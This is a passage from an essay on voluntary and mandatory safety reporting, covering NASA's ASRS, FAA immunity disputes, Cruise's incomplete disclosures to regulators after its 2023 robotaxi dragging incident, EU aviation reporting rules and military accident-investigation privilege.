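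This supports the argument because the crew, whose program promised anonymity, explained a misunderstanding that only they could explain, and the same misunderstanding killed the people on Flight 514. But the story often leaves out how much the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), already knew. United's warning had reached the FAA before the crash, according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996). Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association in *Safety through confidentiality* that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information."

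The Air Force and TWA itself had also told the FAA that pilots could misinterpret the phrase. FAA witnesses testified that they had been unaware of any potential misunderstanding, but the NTSB concluded that the evidence didn't support that testimony. TWA's crews still lacked the specific warning about Dulles that United's pilots had, so a national reporting system might have saved them. Even with candid pilots, though, such a system would have needed somebody to recognize the report as urgent and get it to people who would act.

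### Why the regulator could not run it

In spring 1975 the FAA started its own reporting program. It offered to waive discipline for anyone who promptly reported an incident, and for the others involved, unless the case included a crime, an accident, recklessness, willful misconduct or gross negligence. Connell says the program had received no reports after six months.

Pilots and controllers didn't trust the FAA with the information. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law journal history, traces part of the distrust to an earlier FAA study of near midair collisions. Aviation groups had supplied data for the study and came to believe that the FAA had manipulated some results and omitted others. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, now told the FAA that a reporting system would need someone else to receive the reports. The FAA had offered immunity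 all along, so a promise of immunity was evidently not enough when it came from the agency that did the punishing.

NASA was an obvious alternative. It had no power to discipline pilots, and researchers at its Ames center were studying human error and wanted the data. Under an agreement signed in August 1975, the FAA would pay for the system and provide the immunity, and NASA would collect and analyze the reports. ASRS opened on April 15, 1976.

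### What happens to a report

A pilot reports a near miss to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on a paper or online form. The paper form has a strip at the top for the pilot's name, address and phone number. A staff member with legal or flying experience first checks the report for crimes and accidents, which ASRS does not protect. A report of smuggling goes to the Justice Department and a report of a crash goes to the National Transportation Safety Board, both with the name still attached. The form warns people not to use it to report crimes or accidents.

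Two specialists then read each report within three days to look for urgent hazards, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a 2021 presentation by Hooey, Connell's successor. If something is unclear, an analyst can phone the reporter. In 1979 about 16 percent of reports needed a call, and staff reached roughly 70 percent of those reporters.

Once the analyst has no more questions, ASRS date-stamps the identification strip, mails it back, and keeps no record of the reporter's name. The reporter then holds the only proof of who filed the report and can decide whether to show it to the FAA. Analysts also remove the names of people and companies from the text, make dates and times less precise, and replace airport names with "ZZZ." NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

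The cleaned reports go into a database that anyone can search online, although in 2018 the public version held only about 7 percent of the reports ASRS received. If a report describes a fixable hazard, ASRS alerts whoever has the authority to fix it. After pilots complained that mirrors at a solar plant in the California desert were blinding them, ASRS sent an alert, and the operators eventually repositioned the mirrors. ASRS does not investigate the reports or recommend particular solutions.

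The reporter gets two kinds of protection from punishment. A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement case, except where there was a crime or an accident. The FAA may still hear about a violation from somebody else, such as a controller who watched it happen. It will then waive the fine or license suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

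- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

Even then, the FAA can put the violation on record. The original waiver covered everyone involved in a reported incident, until a dispute in 1979 led to tighter terms. Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without any waiver, but not without the ban on using the reports themselves.

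Because ASRS excludes accidents, it reduces the risk of reporting a near miss without reducing the consequences of having an accident. Given the earlier comparison between the risk of reporting and the risk of silence, this is the right combination for encouraging people to report.

### Protection for companies and products

Most of these rules protect individuals, but the 1976 bargain also protected organizations. NASA's own anniversary histories don't mention this protection. The FAA had asked the main aviation groups to recommend the new system to their members. The groups included associations of private pilots, airline pilots, controllers and business aircraft operators, along with a consumer group. Before they agreed, the FAA had all references to individual carriers and to aircraft makes and models removed from the database.

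Eisenbraun calls the changes minor, describes them in a footnote and does not say who asked for them. They were probably the most valuable terms in the agreement for an organization afraid of losing business or a whole program. Because of them, nobody could search the database for the airline whose crews were most often confused, or count the complaints about one manufacturer's new jet.

Staff stopped removing the make and model of aircraft from reports in 1995, according to the FAA's guide to the database, but they still remove company names, as Hooey's presentation confirms. The current form has a field for the type of aircraft, with "B737" as the example, and instructions to leave out flight and registration numbers.

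The old rule made faults peculiar to one model hard to track, because nobody could see the model. The alerts that Eisenbraun lists from 1979 concern a slick runway, outdated charts, taxiway markings and radio signals. By 1996 NASA was listing an alert about a failed autopilot gyroscope in a Boeing 747-100, and 5 of the 36 alerts from February 2026 concerned aircraft or their equipment. These few examples are what one would expect if the rule hid product faults, but they can't show that it did. Reporting kept growing after the rule ended, but this is weak evidence about manufacturers' fears, because most people who write to ASRS are pilots, who have no particular reason to protect manufacturers.

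In October 2026 the FAA finalized an order that gives organizations a different kind of protection. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the order covers information shared through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry. Safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records that participants volunteer will generally be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The order excludes possible crimes, falsification and reckless conduct, and it doesn't change ASRS. Because the FAA can still read the material, the order would reassure a company worried about newspapers or competitors more than one worried about the FAA.

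Many airlines also run their own reporting programs, which give their pilots limited FAA immunity. According to NASA's paper, a company may be tempted to suppress safety information that makes it look bad or puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Other airlines also learn nothing if the company doesn't share its data, as happened with United's program in 1974. Protecting pilots does nothing to reduce a company's temptation to suppress information.

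### Fifty years of reports

The designers of ASRS expected about 2,000 reports a year. It received 1,464 in its first quarter, according to an early summary, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, and more than 5,000 a year over its first three years. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives an annual figure of 32,000, and by 2017 it was 94,302. In 2025 ASRS received an average of 11,000 reports a month, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million.

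In May 2025 some pilots thought the government was about to shut down NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA (2025) had published a notice asking for comments on, among other things, whether collecting the reports was necessary. In *Is NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Doomed?*, Cowing (2025) took this as a sign that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, was debating whether to keep the system. Two days later he added a correction from NASA's press office, which said the notice was a routine renewal under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The act requires agencies to get regular approval for the forms they ask the public to fill in. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* (Wiles, 2025) reports that AOPA heard the same explanation.

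The review seems to have ended uneventfully. In a second notice in September, NASA raised the expected volume from 100,000 reports a year to 130,000, which includes a related system for railroads. The renewal must have gone through, because the forms are now valid until November 30, 2028, according to a listing of the approved paperwork, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and Related Voluntary Safety Reporting System*.

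### Reports are not a sample

Critics of voluntary reporting point out that it shows what people choose to report, which may differ a lot from what happens. The people who run ASRS agree. NASA's paper says the reports cannot be "considered a representative sample" of the events behind them, and that people sometimes treat them as one anyway. The FAA's guide advises against using them to measure trends. It says that many similar events go unreported, that some people file mainly to reduce their own blame, and that nobody checks most of the accounts. Firsthand memories can also be wrong. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far they dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data.

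The mix of reporters has changed too. In an analysis of the first 14,000 or so reports, 47.5 percent came from pilots and 44.5 percent from controllers. In February 2026, pilots sent 69 percent and controllers 3 percent. Controllers still make mistakes, but they now have a separate reporting program, which may account for much of the change. The ASRS figures are therefore a very poor measure of who makes mistakes.

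Charles Billings, one of the NASA founders of ASRS, said in a remark quoted by Hooey that the value of incident reports lies in studying the stories people tell, "not in quantitative knowledge one can gain from counting adverse events." In an example from Eisenbraun, a controller near Las Vegas told a pilot on a moonless night to descend to 3,500 feet at the pilot's discretion, then gave a new heading. The pilot grew worried about the terrain and asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. This was the second report of its kind, and NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

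Two reports were enough there, whether or not they were typical, so the objection does little to weaken the case for using ASRS to find hazards. But it does rule out using the reports to judge which hazards are most common, whether flying is getting safer, or how many near misses still go unreported.

### More reports and fewer accidents

It is harder to establish whether all this reporting reduces accidents. NASA's 1996 newsletter said that ASRS had saved lives "without any doubt." The 2026 anniversary issue calls the accidents prevented "unknowable," which is closer to what the evidence supports.

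The best evidence for a benefit comes from individual repairs, such as the new procedure at Las Vegas. Of the 130 alerts that ASRS sent in its first quarter, 108 drew a response from the FAA or others, although a response is not always a repair. In 1979 an advisory panel called the system a proven source of safety benefits, but admitted that it had "not yet been the cause of significant changes" in the organizations in national aviation. NASA has since credited it with contributing to some larger reforms, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical stages of flight.

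These examples don't show that safety improves in proportion to the number of reports. ASRS alerts have not increased in proportion to reports. The program issued one alert for every 11 reports in its first quarter and one for every 246 in February 2026. Some of the difference is expected, since a hundred reports of the same confusing sign need only one alert, and reports are also used in research and training.

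Accident records can't settle the matter either. According to an AOPA article on Flight 514, the United States had a major airline disaster about once a year in the 1970s and more recently went 15 years without one. The article credits better communication between pilots and controllers, and devices that warn a crew when the ground is too close. ASRS contributed to some of the work on communication, but nobody can separate its effect from the effects of the other changes. It opened to the whole country at once, so there was no group of American airlines without it for comparison. Twelve other countries have similar systems, and their different starting dates might help, but those countries were also adopting the new cockpit equipment.

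The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety, because either a rise or a fall can be interpreted as improvement. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a program for charter and business operators that received 2,079 reports in 2025. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, ACSF treated a decline in reports as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, but promised to check that people hadn't grown tired of reporting. Earlier that year, it had told AIN that lower participation might explain a decline. NASA, by contrast, presents rising numbers as a success. Both could be right about their own programs. In its midyear review, ACSF (2026) concluded that its data could show where risk was concentrated but could not yet quantify how much the risk had changed.

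A high volume of reports doesn't guarantee that the authorities will deal with a known type of danger. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people (National Academies, *Aviation Safety in the National Capital Region*, 2026). ASRS averaged 11,000 reports a month that year. In November 2026, the National Academies announced its finding that the FAA and the Army had not adequately identified and addressed long-standing weaknesses in how they managed risk around the airport. Some of the hazards remained almost two years after the collision.

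## The case for public accountability

A protected report goes to an authority that may do nothing with it. In 1974, the FAA did not act on United's warning about Dulles. People who want developers to answer publicly for their failures think outsiders should be able to see the evidence and press for a decision.

Advocates of public accountability start with the people who bear the risk. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a robotaxi has no contract with its maker and no share in its profits. If the maker and a regulator quietly agree that a fault is tolerable, they have accepted the risk on the pedestrian's behalf. A pedestrian who doesn't know about the fault can't avoid the car, complain to a legislator or sue. This argument holds even if disclosure doesn't make the cars safer. Similarly, most people would say a patient is entitled to hear about a surgeon's mistake, whether or not the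 surgeon learns anything from admitting it.

Penalties also give people a reason to be careful. A pilot who could lose a license for flying at the wrong altitude may check the altimeter once more, and immunity weakens that incentive on every flight, including the many that produce no report. But penalties deter shortcuts better than they prevent honest misunderstandings. The crew of Flight 514 misunderstood the chart even though their own lives depended on reading it correctly.

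Voluntary reporting is also likely to miss the most serious faults. A company risks little by reporting a trivial fault but has good reason to hide one that would justify closing its program. Immunity for employees doesn't lower r, the chance that reporting such a fault ends the program, but inspections, public records laws and penalties for concealment can raise s, the risk of staying silent.

Finally, some programs ought to end. In the forecast about armed robots, Fahey treats a halt of 10 or 20 years as a loss, but if the robots weren't safe to use near soldiers, a long halt could have been the right decision. A rule that shields programs from bad news keeps dangerous programs running as well as sound ones.

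### Bond's attempt to end immunity

Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in the late 1970s, used the deterrence argument against the Aviation Safety Reporting System. In a speech on March 16, 1979, he announced tougher enforcement and a plan to end what he called "blanket immunity." Eisenbraun quotes him as saying, "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another." Under the plan, reports to NASA would stay confidential and the FAA still couldn't use them as evidence, but filing one would no longer protect a pilot whose violation someone else had seen.

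Under the original waiver, if a controller reported a near collision, both crews escaped punishment unless they had done something much worse than make a mistake. Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116, about a quarter of the total. Enforcement against airlines and their staff had fallen by 22 percent, although traffic was growing.

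Bond also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to protect themselves by filing whenever they might have come close to a violation. This was an abuse if pilots were breaking rules carelessly and using the forms as insurance. But a pilot who files out of self-interest still tells NASA what happened, and the system's designers had offered immunity to make filing attractive.

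Bond didn't think the FAA would lose much if the reports stopped coming. The agency's regional directors had all told him that the system provided no significant data they didn't already have. He added that observers or third parties, who presumably had less need of immunity, had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error. The president of the controllers' union replied that controllers would hesitate to implicate their colleagues. Under Bond's plan the FAA couldn't have used their reports, but Eisenbraun thinks pilots and controllers distrusted the agency too much to take in that distinction.

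Representative John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed the figures. Under the rules, the FAA had to ask NASA within 45 days whether anyone had reported an incident, or lose the right to punish. Burton found that about 28 percent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA missed this deadline, not because anyone had filed a report. In another 40 percent, he found shortcomings in the FAA's equipment or procedures. If those percentages apply to Bond's 116 cases, only about 37 were clearly the result of immunity.

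Defenders of the system also pointed out that only about 3 percent of its 5,500 reports a year concerned enforcement matters. This is consistent with what Bond said, because the two sides were calculating shares of different totals. Three percent of 5,500 is about 165 reports a year, which is a small share of a research database but a large number compared with the 324 cases the agency had completed against airline pilots in two years.

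Bond's opponents included the Aviation Consumer Action Project, which might have been expected to favor punishment. Frank Munley, its safety consultant, said that investigating the causes of hazards would do more good than punishing people regardless of their intent. He also suspected that the FAA wanted to weaken a system whose findings might cast doubt on its policies. Burton called the system the only truly independent source of information about problems in air traffic control. These critics thought the FAA needed watching more than any other organization, and they saw confidential reports from pilots and controllers as a way to do it.

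Bond put the plan on hold before a second hearing and negotiated a compromise. The compromise added the ban on using reports to federal regulations. It also tightened the waiver to roughly its present terms, except that a violation at any time since 1975 disqualified a pilot, whereas now only one in the previous five years does. The FAA had previously dropped a case once it learned of a report, but under the compromise it would finish the investigation.

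Bond got much of what he wanted, and the number of reports kept growing for decades. So it seems pilots didn't need immunity as broad as the original to keep reporting. Nobody knows whether they would have continued if Bond had abolished the waiver completely.

### The near misses missing from the FAA's count

A few years later, the Aviation Consumer Action Project caught the FAA using figures that made it look better than it should have. After air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government fired about three-quarters of them. The FAA then often cited a falling number of near midair collisions as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before, according to *Aviation Safety*, a Congressional Research Service report (Moore, 1987). The figures came from pilots' reports to the FAA, which were separate from the reports NASA collected.

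The consumer group was skeptical and used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the raw reports from FAA field offices. It sampled only three of the agency's nine regions and found a significant number of near misses that nobody had entered in the national database. The FAA investigated and acknowledged that near misses had been rising steadily since the strike. It raised its total for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589. The original figures had left out about 40 percent of the reports in the first year and 49 percent in the second, and had shown an increase of less than 5 percent between the two years instead of the real 24 percent.

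The pilots had reported these events, but the FAA had lost track of them. Inspectors had to investigate a report before it went into the database. They never investigated some reports, and some never reached headquarters in Washington. Delays in this process tend to make the latest year look best, because its reports have had the least time to get through. The count could therefore mislead people even if no one hid anything, and Moore doesn't accuse anyone of hiding reports. But the agency badly wanted to show that the system was safe without the fired controllers, which may help explain why it didn't check a number that supported this.

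The FAA corrected this because outsiders had a legal right to see the raw reports. More protection for pilots wouldn't have fixed it. In January 1985 the FAA's administrator, Donald Engen, ordered staff to log every report as soon as it arrived in Washington and to investigate it within 90 days.

The corrected count was still a poor measure of safety, because pilots could report a near miss at any distance if they felt one had occurred. In 1985 they reported 758. There were 24 midair collisions that year, the second-lowest total in 20 years, and none involved an airliner. The FAA could have been right about safety even though its evidence was bad. The most serious reports were probably more informative. The number in which an airliner and another aircraft came within 100 feet rose from 36 in 1985 to 48 in 1986, which was one reason the NTSB recommended reducing air traffic in the summer of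 1987.

The FAA's October 2026 order rules out this kind of check for most of what companies volunteer to the US Aviation Safety Team. If officials lost half of that material, outsiders would find it much harder to notice.

### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise was a San Francisco robotaxi company that General Motors bought in 2016. By the fall of 2023, its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. On the night of October 2, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, and the Nissan driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023).

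She was seriously injured. Cruise later explained in a statement that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. The car also did not detect that it was already in the outermost lane.

Much of what is known about the next few hours comes from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) released in January 2024. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted that the car had moved again after stopping. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where participants discussed the dragging. Later that day Cruise briefed several public bodies.

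| Public body | What Cruise told or showed it on October 3 | When it received or clearly saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator | Played a video that kept cutting out, and did not mention the dragging | The same afternoon |
| California DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars | Played a video, though the two sides dispute which one, and did not mention the dragging | October 13 |
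| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services | Described the accident by phone without mentioning the dragging | October 19 |
| San Francisco's transit, police and fire departments | Played the full video without trouble, and confirmed the dragging when officials asked | The same afternoon |

The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at that meeting remembered playing the full version over a bad connection, but one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. The phone call is also disputed. In a sworn statement filed by the CPUC (2023), the analyst who took the call said Cruise never offered to share any video. The Cruise employee remembered offering it, and some internal messages from before the dispute support him.

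Nobody disputes that Cruise failed to volunteer the most important fact, that its car had dragged the pedestrian after the initial crash. Before the federal meeting, the company's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly." The team prepared an answer in case officials asked about it, but the officials didn't ask and nobody brought it up. One employee recalled a colleague coming out of the DMV meeting and saying something like "we dodged a bullet." Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the instructions asked for details of what happened after the crash. The third report included it, after GM pressed Cruise to do so.

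Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, a hostile attitude to regulators and a belief that the video needed no explanation. This conclusion has some support, since Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within about three hours of their meeting, and a company determined to hide the dragging would hardly have shown it to the police. But the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the review also leaves out GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise went further than its lawyers had, admitting in an agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

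Cruise was even less candid with the press. Its communications staff told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, and kept saying so for hours after senior members of the team knew it was wrong. The head of communications advised against a correction because it would lead to another round of news stories.

Some of Cruise's internal messages show a company afraid for its business. On the first night, an executive wrote that Cruise was "under siege" from hostile headlines. When NHTSA said it would open an investigation, Cruise described such investigations in its talking points as "reputationally harmful, particularly in a nascent industry." These remarks are weak evidence that fear motivated the silence, since the executive wrote before Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging, and the talking points came after NHTSA had the full video. The decision not to correct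 the press statement is better evidence, because Cruise's leaders made it knowing what had happened and hoping to avoid bad publicity.

Cruise couldn't keep the DMV uninformed for long because so many public bodies were involved. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, and a city politician described it to Forbes, which published the story on October 6.

### What ended the program

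The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on October 24, three weeks after the accident. It said in its order that the cars' behavior showed they were not safe for the public and, separately, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the second movement.

The first ground for the suspension would have applied even if Cruise had been fully open, but its silence probably influenced the decision. The DMV had the full video by October 13 but let the cars keep running for another 11 days. The day before the suspension, a political consultant told Cruise that the DMV was furious because it believed it had not seen the whole video.

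The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size. The CPUC imposed the maximum it could, $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had earlier offered $75,000 and asked for private dispute resolution. A CPUC judge refused because Cruise was the only party to the case and would have been negotiating with itself (CPUC, 2024). NHTSA's penalty was $1.5 million. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

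Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. Its chief executive and much of its senior leadership left, and it laid off many other employees. According to NBC Bay Area, its California passenger permit was still suspended in June 2024, with no date for reinstatement.

Around the time of the CPUC fine, GM was planning to put another $850 million into Cruise so that testing could resume, according to a headline in EVMagz. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

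The accident alone probably didn't end the program. Another driver had caused the first impact, and Cruise had a software fix within about a month. The accident certainly didn't shut down the industry, since Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept carrying passengers in San Francisco and expanded to other cities. Cruise's silence did more damage, because the company lost its regulators' trust and most of its leaders as a result. It probably also kept Cruise off the road longer while Waymo grew.

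GM cited cost when it gave up on Cruise, and the lost year had made that cost harder to justify. GM might have given up anyway, as Ford and Volkswagen did when they stopped funding Argo AI, another self-driving company, in 2022 without any comparable scandal. Probably Cruise was already an expensive, risky investment, and its handling of the accident gave GM less reason to keep funding it.

The lesson about candor is less clear to other developers than it should be, because the DMV gave both grounds at once. The order doesn't show whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had explained the dragging on October 3. If the DMV would have suspended them anyway, honesty would only have made Cruise lose them three weeks sooner. A regulator that wants companies to report bad news has to treat those that come forward noticeably better than those it catches, and do so where other companies can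 see it.

### What other companies may stop writing down

Penalties for concealment apply only when somebody discovers it, and discovery often depends on what people wrote at the time. Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents from Cruise, including e-mails, texts and chat messages, and used them to work out who knew about the dragging and when, almost to the minute. Luu, who published detailed notes on the firm's review, argues that the behavior it condemned is normal in technology companies and that Cruise was probably more open than most.

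The engineer's 3:45 a.m. message reached a chat channel with 77 colleagues before anyone had discussed the problem across the company. It also helped prove what Cruise knew before meeting its regulators. A lawyer at another company might conclude that employees should write less, since a phone call would have left much less evidence. But if engineers become afraid to report dangerous faults in writing, their colleagues will learn about them more slowly.

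Cruise already had some of the habits that would make a record harder to use. Many of the messages carried the letters "ACP," apparently for attorney-client privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. A contractor who took photos and videos at the scene said he had instructions to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of uploading the videos to the usual chat channel. He thought this was to protect the injured woman's privacy, and it may well have been. Another company could give the same instruction to keep the images out of its files.

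There is no good evidence that companies have put less in writing since the Cruise case, though such a change would be hard to detect. Regulators can solve part of the problem by requiring automatic recording. Cruise's cameras filmed the dragging automatically, and the DMV could demand the footage. But no camera could have shown that the company's lawyers had discussed the dragging before they met NHTSA, a fact that came out because an employee took notes.

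## The case for separate protected and public channels

A single reporting system has trouble offering both protection and publicity. A robotaxi company's engineers may avoid putting a dangerous fault in writing if the report will be public, but other road users may never learn of the fault if the report is confidential. Supporters of a third view would therefore run two channels. Developers would report accidents publicly to authorities who can punish them, and would report near misses through a protected channel to people who study the incidents but have no power to punish.

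The case for this split is that some events are easier to hide than others. An accident usually leaves an injured person or a wreck and will probably come out anyway, so a harsh response to accidents does little to discourage reporting. A near miss may leave no evidence except the crew's memory, so staying silent carries little risk, and reporting has to carry even less if crews are to come forward.

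Chance often decides which channel an event belongs in. The United crew and the crew of Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach to Dulles, but only Flight 514 hit the mountain. Under a two-channel rule, the United crew's mistake would stay confidential and the other would become public, although neither crew was more at fault. Supporters can reply that the families of the dead have a claim to an explanation, which nobody has after a safe landing. That is reasonable, but unless the protected channel also published what it learned, the public would hear of a hazard only after it had killed somebody.

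### Who decides what was an honest mistake

Most protected channels rely on a just culture to decide whom they shield. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs incident reporting in civil aviation, defines a just culture as one that spares people punishment for decisions that fit their training and experience, but not for gross negligence, deliberate violations or destructive acts.

Although the definition is easy to accept, it is hard to apply. The captain of Flight 514 noticed the higher minimum altitude on the chart but decided he could go lower. One investigator might conclude that the crew was careful and the chart was bad, while another might conclude that the captain saw the right number and talked himself out of using it. Both know about the mountain, which makes the risk look more obvious than it did in the cockpit.

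Everyone who could make this judgment has a drawback. An employer knows the work best, but a company that is afraid for its aircraft has a reason to find the pilot reckless, since that protects the aircraft's reputation. A regulator has the expertise, but pilots distrusted the FAA because it could punish them. A court has no stake in the aircraft, but it may know little about flying and usually hears about a case only after somebody has died.

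Before deciding whether to report an event, the reporter has to guess who will judge it and how. A just culture therefore gives less assurance than full immunity. It reassures people who are sure their mistake was innocent, but does less for those who knowingly took a shortcut and can't tell how it will be judged. Some of the most useful reports would come from the second group, because the shortcuts one crew takes are often widespread.

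### Europe's duty to report

EU Regulation 376/2014 makes reporting many near misses compulsory. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, ground handlers and people who design or build aircraft have 72 hours to report any event that appears on an official list and may pose a significant risk, such as a near collision. Their employer then has up to 72 hours to notify the national authority or, in some cases, the EU's aviation safety agency. If the employer's analysis finds an actual or potential risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final ones within three months. Every organization must also run a voluntary reporting system for anything not on the list. The rules have applied since November 2015. Denmark had passed its own law on protected reporting in 2001.

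In return, reporters get several protections:

- National authorities may not record anyone's name or address in their databases.
- Employers may not penalize staff on the basis of a report.
- Governments may not start proceedings over an inadvertent violation that they know about only because someone reported it.
- In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use a report against the person who made it or the people it mentions.

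The last three protections lapse in cases of wilful misconduct, or where someone showed both a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility. The regulation also makes silence riskier, because according to its preamble, people who intentionally fail to report an event they were obliged to report should lose protection too, even if a colleague's report mentions them.

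This protection has large gaps. National criminal law takes precedence over the ban on proceedings, and injured people can still sue. Countries may choose to extend the protection to criminal and civil cases, so how well a pilot is protected depends partly on where the event happened.

National databases need only be "disidentified," which means removing people's names and addresses, rather than "anonymised," which also means removing the company's name and anything else that would identify it. The required fields include the operator and the aircraft's model and serial number, so the authority that can ground an aircraft knows exactly which one had the problem. Nobody may use the reports to assign blame or liability, which gives manufacturers some protection. But the regulation leaves authorities free to take "any action necessary for maintaining or improving aviation safety," which could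 include grounding a whole fleet.

The public sees much less. Outsiders can request records from the EU's central database only if they belong to a listed group, such as manufacturers, airlines, researchers or pilots. Journalists and passenger groups are not on the list. Each country must publish a yearly review, but it can include only aggregated and anonymised information. The American consumer group that caught the FAA undercounting near midair collisions would have found that much harder to do in Europe.

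In its evaluation, the European Commission credited the regulation with increasing the number and quality of reports, but acknowledged difficulties in applying the just culture provisions. It is unclear how much the protection contributed to the increase, because people also had a legal duty to report.

### Two military investigations of one crash

The US armed forces can investigate the same accident twice. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), last amended in 2019, sets the rules. A safety investigation is meant to prevent future accidents, while a legal investigation collects evidence for lawsuits, discipline and public release. Nobody may work on both for the same accident, and full-time safety staff may not sit on any legal board. The safety team gives the legal investigators physical evidence and factual documents but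 withholds what witnesses told it in confidence.

Suppose a SWORDS operator had sent a wrong command and wounded a soldier. A safety investigator could have promised confidentiality, and the operator could then have admitted the mistake. Legal investigators would have had the robot and any log of its commands, but they would have had to question the operator separately, and the privilege would not have covered those answers. The promise must be explicit and on record. Investigators may give it only when they need it to get frank testimony, and may not give it routinely to all witnesses.

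The services may not use privileged material to discipline anyone or determine liability. The privilege also covers the safety board's conclusions about the cause. One benefit is speed. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* describes boards that meet within days of an accident and have about 30 days to report, spending the first week to ten days gathering facts and interviewing witnesses.

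The department justifies the privilege by citing the military's need to learn quickly and accurately why accidents happen. The courts have accepted a version of that argument. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a federal appeals court let the Air Force withhold confidential testimony in a lawsuit, and in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act doesn't require the release of such testimony. Congress also recognized the division in the U.S. Code's *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations*, which provides for public disclosure of certain information from accident investigations but excludes safety investigations from its definition of them. In a criminal trial, however, a judge can examine the privileged material privately and order the release of limited parts if a fair trial requires it.

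The commanders who run a troubled program still see the privileged findings, because informing them is the purpose of the investigation. Congress has less access. The chair and the senior minority member of each armed services committee can ask for a briefing and read the relevant parts, but they may not share them with other members, so most of the legislators who vote on a program's funding have to rely on the public version.

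The system is also designed mainly for accidents. The department requires investigations above set levels of injury or damage and lets each service decide how to handle lesser events. If a gun swung toward its crew but hurt no one, the event could easily fall below those levels.

### What bereaved families object to

Only some of the complaints from service members' families concern the privilege itself. *Osprey Safety Investigation Stalls in Congress, Angering Gold Star Families* (2025) reports that relatives of five Marines who died in the crash of an Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors, have sued its manufacturers over what they say are unaddressed flaws. In a case like this, the families can get the factual parts of a safety report but not the board's view of what went wrong. The manufacturer might know that view, because the services can share privileged analysis with a contractor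 that has a safety reason to see it and signs a nondisclosure agreement. If so, the company has to keep the analysis out of the lawsuit even though its engineers have read it.

An earlier Osprey crash, in 2000, shows how the public channel can fail too. The Daily Beast's *When the Tragedy of Two Marines Killed in a Crash* is about Connie Gruber, whose husband was one of the pilots. The accident report she received had found nothing "that we would characterize as negligence, deliberate pilot error" or mechanical failure. But a later Marine Corps press statement called the pilots' drive to accomplish the mission the apparent "fatal factor." Releasing the report didn't protect the pilots' reputations, because the Marine Corps had investigated itself and also interpreted the findings for the press.

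A service's silence is a separate grievance for families. *Families of Those Killed in Black Hawk Collision with Jet* (2025) reports that 168 relatives of people killed in the collision near Reagan National Airport wrote to the Army in July 2025 to complain that they had heard almost nothing from it. They pointed out that other agencies had talked to them without compromising investigations. The safety privilege covers testimony and analysis, but it doesn't stop a service from meeting the bereaved.

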